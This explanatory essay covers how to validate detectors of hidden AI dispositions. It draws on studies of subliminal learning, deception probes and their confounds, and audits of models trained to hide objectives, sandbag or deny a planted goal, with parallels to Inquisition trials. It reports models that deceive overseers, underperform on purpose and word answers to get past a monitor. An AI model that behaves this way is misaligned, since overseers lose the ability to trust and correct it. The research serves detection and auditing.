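Models can also acquire tendencies from the output of other models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the tendency, and called the effect *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reported a replication in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed badly formatted lists and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a comparison student on lists from a copy that had not been told it loved an animal. They repeated each student's training five times.

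Qwen2.5-7B students often picked up the teacher's preference. The effect was larger for politicians. The student whose teacher had the Donald Trump instruction named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the comparison student. But students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

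A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's lists of numbers from the comparison teacher's. Both teachers overused numbers such as 123 and 678, and the overuse had no connection to pandas.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. The pattern slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and training on those numbers gives the student a similar pattern. In a different model, the pattern for cats may affect numbers differently. Qwen and another model, OLMo, each got better at predicting their own biased lists when, for each model, a pattern taken from that model was added, but OLMo's pattern made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

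### When ancestry is good evidence

A company that learns its model was trained on text from another model with a harmful tendency may want to know whether its own model has inherited the tendency. The Trump experiment shows that knowing the base model is not enough to answer this. Both students came from the same Qwen model and learned to continue lists of numbers in the same format, but only one had a teacher with the preference. Knowing which teacher each student had would have been very informative, though the same knowledge about two Ministral students would have been nearly useless.

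Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning occurred when researchers trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the instructions in the test. In one version, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training and in 12.9 percent when they were missing, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. A tester who left out those instructions might wrongly conclude that the student had inherited almost nothing.

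A company also can't clear its model just by showing that the teacher had a different base. Some later experiments found transfer without shared starting weights:

- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits passed in both directions between two small Pythia models of different sizes.
- *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found transfer to different student models when researchers used a biased model to select pairs of preferred and rejected answers for training.

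By contrast, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied student models that received only scores from a judge model. Traits could pass through the scores, but they detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model.

Even when a trait passes from teacher to student, it may not be the one the company is looking for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colours, and found that students also gained related preferences, often more strongly than the teacher's own. Knowing the teacher's favourite animal might therefore give only a rough idea of the student's.

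Ancestry is most useful as evidence when there is a specific route by which the tendency could have passed from one model to another, and experiments with that kind of model and training have shown that tendencies can pass that way. If two models only share phrases or favourite numbers, they may have learned them from similar text, just as conversos might marry within their community without sharing a faith. The company could test its suspicion by training another copy in the same way, but on text from a teacher that lacks the tendency. If both copies behave alike, the suspect teacher probably made no difference.

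### Measuring the wider disposition

In all these experiments, researchers still infer the wider disposition from behaviour. They usually have another model judge whether an answer or action is misaligned, and the judge can be wrong. Golechha and colleagues found that judges designed for Claude marked some open models as misaligned when they had written gibberish, misread the question or discussed a topic academically. They replaced these judges with a stricter one, which still measures behaviour in a test.

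The choice of test can also change the conclusion. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models ordinary safety training, the misconduct vanished in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some task-based tests. An experimenter who used only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the models lacked the wider disposition and counted their cheating as a false positive.

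The researchers also chose what to train into these models, often using a high concentration of bad examples. We therefore can't use the rates of misbehaviour they found to estimate how often a cheating model in ordinary use has a wider disposition to misbehave. Such a model may have learned to cheat both on tasks where cheating was allowed and on tasks where it was not, and its developer may not know which tasks shaped its disposition.

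Developers can at least check their records of the training instructions, which customers seldom see. This already matters for Claude, which Anthropic has begun training with permission of this kind. A customer who catches Claude cheating on a programming test can't tell from the cheating alone whether it learned the shortcut with or without permission.

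## Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A model's customers see only its behavior, such as cheating, but its developer, or anyone with a copy of an open model, can also record the numbers it computes while it produces a reply. Some researchers hope that these numbers differ between honest and deceptive replies even when the words look the same. Their usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on this internal activity to detect a property such as deception.

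Inquisitors had nothing like this, but a probe's score is still a sign, and something other than deception may raise it.

### How a probe works

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used these lists in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which much later work builds on. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and repeat the method in *Did you lie?* (2026).

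To get labelled examples, the researchers instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive and had a user ask for a fact. In both cases they inserted the same true statement as the model's reply, leaving off the last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the numbers had to come from the instructions.

They then recorded the numbers at one layer and fitted a linear classifier, which gives each position in the list a weight. For a reply of *n* tokens, the probe's score is

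score = (*w* · *h*₁ + *w* · *h*₂ + … + *w* · *h*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *h*₁ is the list of numbers for the first token, *w* is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the lists had only two numbers, weights of 2 and −1 would give a token with the numbers 3 and 1 a score of 5. The simplest way to find the weights is to subtract the average list for the honest examples from the average list for the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate the two groups.

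The researchers set the threshold for flagging by running the probe on ordinary answers to everyday requests and finding a score that only 1 percent of those answers would exceed. The probe flags any new reply that scores above this threshold.

They reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at that setting. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had mistakenly set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the averages for whole replies. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught in a set of role-playing stories fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

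The 1 percent figure has the same weakness as a survey of Old Christian kitchens. When a model plays a character, its honest replies may resemble deceptive ones much more than everyday answers do. The probe could flag far more than 1 percent of those replies, and the threshold test would not show this because it used only everyday answers.

### What the labels leave open

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be what the researchers had in mind. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret number, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the probe could have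 learned either one.

Jayabahu then tried the probe on a version of Google's Gemma that had learned to always lie to rivals. The probe got the secret backwards in nearly every conversation with a rival, with an AUROC of 0.006. *AUROC* is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random one without it. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that is always backwards scores 0.

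The first probe scored 0.006, but a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activity. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have found a copy of the number in the instructions. Its success still shows that the information was there. The first probe's score was therefore no evidence that the model had lost the information, although a tester who saw only that score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

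### Separating truth from what usually comes with it

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested nine earlier probes on three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They had each model play fifteen characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. This gave them 8,916 replies, half of them false statements in character and half true answers from the model as an ordinary assistant. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says as an assistant, even if it suited the character.

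Six of the nine probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama's replies. But all the false replies came after a character's instructions and all the true ones came after the assistant's, so a probe could score well just by telling the instructions apart. When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the character's instructions, many scores fell sharply. The score of the instruction-trained probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.86 to 0.44 on Llama, from 0.95 to 0.61 on Gemma 3 and from 0.92 to 0.61 on Gemma 4. Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads a model's activity as it answers the question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 on Llama and from 1.00 to 0.17 on Gemma 4.

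To find out why, the team built three sets of examples in which the truth comes apart from something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: models normally give true answers a higher probability than false ones. Here a long quiz awards points for wrong answers, so by the last round the model finds the false answer more likely.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions allow the reply to agree or disagree with her, and the true answer disagrees.
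- Compliance: the instructions require a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer appears in square ones.

The table gives each probe's AUROC on Llama, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, in that order.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.91 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.51 |
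| Similar statements as chat replies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.18 / 0.88 | 0.17 / 0.07 / 0.29 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.59 / 0.87 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.72 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.39 / 0.11 / 0.80 |
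| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 0.63 / 0.99 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.64 / 0.68 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.99 / 0.36 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 / 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.49 / 0.97 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 / 0.57 / 0.48 | 0.00 / 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.96 / 0.08 / 0.55 |
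| The team's new training set | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 |

Compliance caused the most trouble. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4. The ninth scored 0.03 on Nora's sums, which means it nearly always rated a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a correct answer in the wrong ones. The team's explanation is that developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest reply usually breaks a rule as well, and a probe can learn to detect rule-breaking instead of dishonesty. A truthful reply that ignores a formatting instruction may then look deceptive, much as a sincere Catholic who cooked like her mother could look like a secret Jew.

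A probe's success on one model also did not reliably predict its success on another. The probe trained on replies that repeated or contradicted given facts scored 0.99 for compliance on Gemma 3 but 0.03 on Llama.

Cooney and colleagues point out that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case its reply is false but not a lie. If that happened in the test with the fifteen characters, a probe that did not flag the flat-earther was right. This possibility does not explain why some probes failed the brackets test, because the model in that test was not playing someone who thinks 7 + 6 is 11.

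### Matched pairs and unfamiliar lies

Researchers often try to remove confounds with *matched pairs*, examples that are as alike as possible except for the property of interest. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the honest and deceptive instructions from the 2025 study to train five probes on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out pairs of the same kind.

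They then tried two kinds of unfamiliar lie. In one example, a salesman assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The reply is the same in both halves of the pair, but the instructions say the shirt contains cotton in one and not in the other. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on such cases. In another example, a student with a late assignment either admits to poor planning or blames a grandmother's surgery. The story is the same in both halves but the replies differ, and on these cases the scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.71. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 7.8 percent of these lies.

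The T-shirt case closely resembles the training examples, since both change the instructions and keep the reply the same. A matched pair can rule out only the features its two halves share as causes of a difference in internal activity. It can't show that a different sort of lie will produce the same activity. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their model was too small, because the original probe scored 0.96 on the student's kind of lie with a Llama model almost nine times the size. They did not test a larger model.

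They also trained probes to detect *sycophancy*, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. To keep the probes from simply detecting agreement, they included cases where the user was right and the model agreed, which made up 29 percent of the honest training examples. But they did not measure how well the probes separated honest agreement from sycophantic agreement. Their best score on a new subject, 0.88, may therefore partly reflect detection of any agreement with the user.

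### One denial, honest or false

The strongest recent evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 labelled conversations covering many kinds of falsehood and trained more elaborate probes on them, some combining activity from several layers. They then tested two models that both denied having the same secret goal, though only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, yet a probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials and only 3 percent of the honest ones.

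Reading a model's internal activity can distinguish cases that look the same from outside, at least where researchers have planted the secret and know the answer. An inquisitor facing two women who both soaked their meat and both denied being Jews had no such test.

Across eight models with planted goals, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.90 for five, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one. The researchers also tried a simpler measure, asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for each. Like the probes, it uses numbers that a reader of the conversation can't see, but it needs no training on labelled lies.

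Cooney and colleagues had much less success with earlier methods on models with planted secrets. Their main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears. The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on models told to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie, barely better than guessing. A badly placed threshold can lower balanced accuracy, but the probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell, from 0.91 to 0.75. Seven of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* came from Cooney and colleagues' study. The newer probe's median AUROC across the eight was 0.91, so the larger training set and newer design probably helped.

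The eighth model showed a different limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials to business customers, but only 2 percent of the denials when free users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model, when talking to free users, in some sense "believes" it has no such goal. The probe may have been right about those conversations, but a tester who looked only at them would have missed what the model does with business customers.

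### One million replies

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a company runs one on a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 replies. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9 percent, are correct.

This invented probe is much stronger evidence than avoiding pork was in the invented town, with a likelihood ratio of 95 rather than 3. But deception is far rarer among the replies than secret observance was among the households, at one in 10,000 compared with one in ten. For half its alarms to be right, the probe would have to flag at most about one in 10,500 honest replies.

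A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples overall. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for false statements by AI agents. The probe detected 56.8 percent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent.

The false alarm rate may also be higher than the 1 percent the company expects. If 50,000 of the honest replies come from role-play and the probe flags 20 percent of those, false alarms nearly double to about 19,500, even though the 1 percent rate was correct for the everyday answers used in the test.

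### What a weak detector can do

A company can treat each alarm as a reason to read a reply more closely, not as proof of deception. If its staff read the 10,094 replies that the probe flagged, they would find 95 deceptive ones, whereas they would expect to find one among the same number chosen at random. If they cannot read all the flagged replies, they can start with those that scored highest. A closer reading also does not harm an honest model, whereas Lucía Núñez spent nearly five months in prison before the judges at Valladolid acquitted her.

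Cooney and colleagues call this use of probes the "weak hope", under which a probe can be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, and they think current methods fall well short of that. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the more modest use on AI agents secretly instructed to do something the user had not asked for. They compared probes with another language model that read the agent's actions, measuring the share of the agent's steps each caught after the secret task began. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their best probe on one large Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more, and it took much less compute to run, but they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

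A second check can also remove many false alarms if it is independent of the first. Customs learned in the same home are not independent of each other. In the invented company, an independent check with the same error rates would leave about 90 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones flagged, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be correct.

Researchers can also train a probe against a known confound. von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instructions told the model always to answer "No", or always "Yes", when that was wrong. They labelled the correct answer honest even though it disobeyed the instructions. The resulting probe passed all three of their tests on all three models, as they had designed it to. Its results with the fifteen characters are better evidence, because its training included no such characters. When both kinds of reply were given under the character's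 instructions, it scored at least 0.90 on every model.

The same approach has worked for probes for test awareness. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to separate exam questions from ordinary requests, then rewrote ordinary requests in the format of exam questions. The probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. A new probe, trained on examples that combined each format with each purpose, classified 7.2 percent of them as tests. The experiment used one small model, and the new probe was tested on examples from the same collections it was trained on, so it may do worse elsewhere.

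This remedy requires researchers to know what the confound is. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance almost perfectly, yet it scored 0.17 when true and false replies both followed a character's instructions. Some other confound must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know what it is. Finding out is harder because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

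## How to validate a sign of an AI disposition

Suppose a company wants an AI model to choose its suppliers but worries that the model secretly favours one of them, Halden. The company's staff have a probe that they think detects when a model is being dishonest about suppliers. Before relying on the probe, they need to know how often it flags a biased model and how often it flags an unbiased one.

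### Define the disposition and find known cases

The staff first have to define the bias without mentioning the probe. They might say that a biased model recommends Halden's offer more often than the same offer under another name. They can then test any model with pairs of offers that differ only in the name. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took this approach in *How to train your model organism* with medical biases they had trained into models. One bias was a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, so they compared the model's answers to case descriptions with and without the detail that the patient was a woman.

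The staff need a probe only for situations in which they can't run such a test, like a negotiation over a real contract.

Inquisitors' manuals defined heresy separately from its signs, but judges could recognise it only through the customs and confessions they were trying to interpret.

Next, the staff need some models they know to be biased and some they know to be unbiased. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that natural cases are hard to use because the truth about them is often unknown and confounds are difficult to control. Researchers therefore usually plant a disposition in a copy of an ordinary model and call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study. The Inquisition instead relied on confessions, and threatened people who would not confess.

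Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model an objective, a form of reward hacking, and trained the model to hide it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Human teams are expensive, and they can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. The investigator questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses to be right. The researchers repeated this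 16 times with each tool on each model.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text, from prompts that another model wrote | 58.0% |
| Many invented user messages, produced in a similar way | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool had fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
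| Replies produced while steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last result is the most relevant to the Inquisition because it shows that a method that makes confessions more common can also make false ones more common. The researchers made a steering vector from honest and dishonest replies, hoping to draw out the truth, but the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

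### Include models with nothing to find

AuditBench can't provide a false-positive rate, because all 56 of its models have something planted in them. Its investigator would have produced ten guesses about an ordinary model too. The game that Marks and colleagues ran had no harmless models either, so a team that always reported a hidden objective could not have wrongly flagged a harmless model, though it could have named the wrong objective.

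Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere included harmless models in the experiment reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests. Another team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. In the first round, it wrongly suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming.

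The harmless models were good decoys. One of them, like one of the sandbaggers, used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. These odd habits did not affect the models' accuracy, but they misled both the probes and the people reading transcripts.

The company needs the same kind of comparison. Its reference group should include models that were trained on thousands of pages of Halden's manuals and mention its products constantly, but recommend its offers no more often than identical offers from other companies. The classroom data served this purpose for insecure code. Checking only models that were never trained on text about Halden would be like judging converso households by Old Christian ones, although the tribunals had no reference group.

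### Set the threshold, judge blind and report both errors

The staff should choose the score that counts as a flag using one set of models, then test it on another. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can make almost any probe look good. Taylor and colleagues set their rule beforehand, whereas inquisitors adjusted the standard to the defendant. To win under Taylor and colleagues' rule, the investigators had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for every sandbagger and at 50 percent or less for every harmless model.

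Whoever interprets the evidence should not know which models have the planted bias. In some of its tests, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator that saw a tool's output and guessed the hidden behaviour, and a separate judge that knew the answer and scored the guess. An inquisitor, by contrast, began by asking about the defendant's ancestry, which could influence how he interpreted the later evidence.

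The staff then have to report the hit rate and the false-positive rate together, because a low false-positive rate may mean only that a detector seldom flags anything. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) dealt with this problem in AI models that check reasoning for mistakes. It tested them on reasoning that people had verified as correct and on reasoning known to contain errors, which separated how well a model told the two apart from how readily it flagged anything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a procedure for auditing AI agents that also reports a false-flag rate beside the detection rate. The Inquisition kept detailed records of individual trials but calculated neither rate.

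Both rates need a margin of error. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that a detector clears all of *n* harmless models is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose the probe flags none of the company's 20 unbiased models. A probe with a false-positive rate of 14 percent would still produce that result about one time in twenty, so the staff can't rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, they would need to test about 300 unbiased models and get no false alarms. Three hundred conversations with one model would not be a substitute, because whatever makes that model look biased or unbiased to the probe may affect every conversation.

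In the sandbagging game, three false alarms out of three is a bad result, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 29 to 100 percent. The harmless models were also included to fool the investigators, so the rate for ordinary harmless models may be lower.

### Test the method on claims known to be false

A method may confirm whatever its user already believes. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for this fault in grammar research. Linguists often test whether a language model distinguishes two grammatical constructions by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. Dunn and Eida asked what would happen if the two constructions were really one.

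One study used 100 English sentences of each of five types, such as passives. Linguists would treat each type as a single construction. A sorting program divided each set in two according to the internal activity of a small model called Pythia, and a classifier was then used to tell the halves apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on these false distinctions and between 0.79 and 0.93 on the real distinctions between the five types. In one case the program could not find two groups to test.

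The classifier was bound to score well because the program had made the groups from the same internal activity that the classifier took as input. Researchers can do this kind of circular analysis without noticing.

Another of Dunn and Eida's experiments doesn't have this weakness. They invented names for constructions, such as "Reverted Focus", and asked GPT-4 to pick the three examples out of six sentences. All six had the same construction, so there was no distinction to find. In all but a handful of cases, GPT-4 picked sentences instead of saying that nothing matched, and it grouped the same ones together more than 90 percent of the time. Dunn and Eida don't say how consistent random choices would have been, so the 90 percent is hard to judge, but it is still worrying that GPT-4 so readily found examples of something imaginary.

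The company can run similar tests. It could label half of its unbiased models "biased" at random and see whether the probe can learn the difference. It could also ask its auditors to investigate a bias towards a supplier that does not exist. If they find one as often as they find a bias towards Halden, their findings about Halden are very weak evidence.

### Check other signs, change the cause and repeat

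Suppose the staff also notice that biased models seldom criticise Halden, and want to use this as a second sign. They test 200 unbiased models and find each sign in 20 of them. If the signs were independent among unbiased models, about two models would show both. If 15 do, the signs probably have a common cause, such as the manuals, and the second adds little evidence. The staff should make the same count among the biased models. An inquisitor who counted the bacon, the blood and the suet separately had not checked whether these signs were independent.

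The staff can also alter the suspected cause of the sign and see whether the sign changes. The essay *on model organisms 1*, about the use of that term in AI research, describes how biologists remove a gene from a mouse to learn what it does. If removing the gene turns brown mice white, the gene has something to do with the pigment, but it may produce only an ingredient. If the staff retrain a model without Halden's manuals and both its bias and its probe score fall, they still don't know whether the probe was detecting the bias or the training on the manuals.

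Researchers need to change a model's bias and its knowledge of Halden separately. Inquisitors could not run this kind of test because they could not change a defendant's upbringing. Researchers could train a biased model to treat identical offers equally, while leaving its knowledge of Halden alone. If the score measures bias, it should fall. They could then give an unbiased model the manuals, and the score should stay low.

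Finally, the staff should repeat the test on models that played no part in developing the probe, because a test that works on some models may fail on others. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours by different training methods. The investigator's average success across tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the models that were easiest to audit to 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that helped the investigator with the easier models often made its results worse on the harder ones. Inquisition tribunals from the Canary Islands to Mexico used lists of Jewish customs, and no inquisitor is known to have tested the lists in either place.

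### Whether planted dispositions resemble natural ones

The company could do all this and still be misled, if a planted bias differs from one that arises in ordinary training. Smith and colleagues raise this objection about deception. They are most concerned with a system that acts because of what it expects someone else to believe, like a poker player who bluffs. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets the door opened, without expecting anyone to believe anything. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. A detector that works on that model might miss a model that bluffs.

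Telling a model to lie doesn't solve the problem. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a published honesty test, in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini told the lie but also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing a scene with no intention of deceiving anybody.

Natural examples are more realistic but harder to label. Researchers once rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could have been a plan to fool the monitor or a habit of wording that training had reinforced. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but say that only further investigation could confirm this.

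One reply is to define the target by what a model does. The company wants to know whether its model will recommend Halden unfairly, and it can measure that without deciding whether the model intends to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues accept that measuring behaviour alone might be a promising practical approach, although it would not strictly count as detecting deception. This definition removes much of the difficulty over labels, but a bias picked up in ordinary training may still leave different traces in a model's internal activity from one that researchers planted.

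There is good evidence that the way a disposition is planted affects how easily it can be found. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the strength of each quirk across methods so that differences in strength would not affect how easy it was to find. Tools that read the models' internal activity still did much better or worse depending on the method. They often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. They generally did much worse when a model had learned the quirk from another model's output.

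That suggests tests on planted dispositions overstate how well detectors work, but such tests can also understate it. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules about buying cars. The training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the original model's. When Wang's team retrained the models by a gentler method, one tool for reading internal activity tended to improve most on those whose general abilities recovered most. In that case, the damage seems to have made the rules harder to find.

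Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports other damage, including in some AuditBench models. The training documents for these models described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. In one group, 15.2 percent of 18,584 outputs mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, sometimes in reply to questions unrelated to AI. An auditing tool could score well by detecting these leaks, which a natural disposition might not produce. One of AuditBench's creators replied that its main results came from a different set of models, built on Llama. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for a hard test of auditors.

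Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to test a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally good AI players compete in a game that sometimes rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. The game needs careful design, because a detector might learn to recognise which role a player has instead of when the player is lying.

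None of these replies shows that a detector will work on the natural case. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether it will. They do not claim that it will fail, and simple training examples have often been enough in machine learning. For now, the company's best course is to plant the bias in several different ways and trust the probe only as much as its worst result justifies.

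### What testers can do with a model

An inquisitor could not have followed this procedure. Besides retraining a model and reading its internal activity, testers can copy it, ask each copy the same question and know that no copy has seen the others' answers. They can also restore an earlier version if an experiment goes wrong.

Testers can sometimes remove a disposition without deciding whether the model has it. In the sandbagging study, training on one correct answer to a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants an accurate measurement can give every model this training without deciding which ones are sandbagging.

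In other respects, people are easier to interpret than models. Smith and colleagues point out that a model's apparent beliefs depend much more on context than a person's do. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make the model drop the claim, and they think the instruction may really have changed what it believed it was. We also know roughly what people and animals want, which helps us infer what they believe from what they do. Researchers still disagree about what language models want, if anything.

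### How sure a tester has to be

Unlike secret Judaism, an undetected disposition in an AI system might do serious damage, so the company has to weigh the cost of missing a biased model against the cost of acting on a harmless one. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged model is biased, *m* the net harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

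*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*)

*Audits as Evidence* (2019) derives a rule of this form for deciding when to investigate suspected discrimination, and shows that following the rule keeps the expected share of wrong investigations at or below *m* ÷ (*c* + *m*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a biased model would cost the company £100 million and that any one of three responses would prevent the loss. Suppose also that 1 percent of such models are biased and that the probe flags 80 percent of the biased ones.

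| Response to a flag | Cost if the model is harmless | Share of wrong flags the company can tolerate | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | £2 million | 98% | 40% |
| Delaying release | £25 million | 80% | 3.2% |
| Withdrawing the model | £300 million | 25% | 0.27% |

The same probe could be reliable enough to justify more tests but far too unreliable to justify withdrawing the model. If further testing caught only half of the biased models, it would prevent half as much harm on average, and the tolerable false-positive rate would fall from 40 to 20 percent.

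The stricter limits are also much harder to verify. By the earlier formula, the company would need about six unbiased models, with no false alarms, to support a limit of 40 percent, about 92 to support 3.2 percent, and about 1,100 to support 0.27 percent. Few developers could assemble 1,100 suitable models, so a probe's flag alone will seldom justify withdrawal with costs like these. Smith and colleagues likewise want evidence that a detector works before anyone takes costly steps based on its results, such as pausing deployment.

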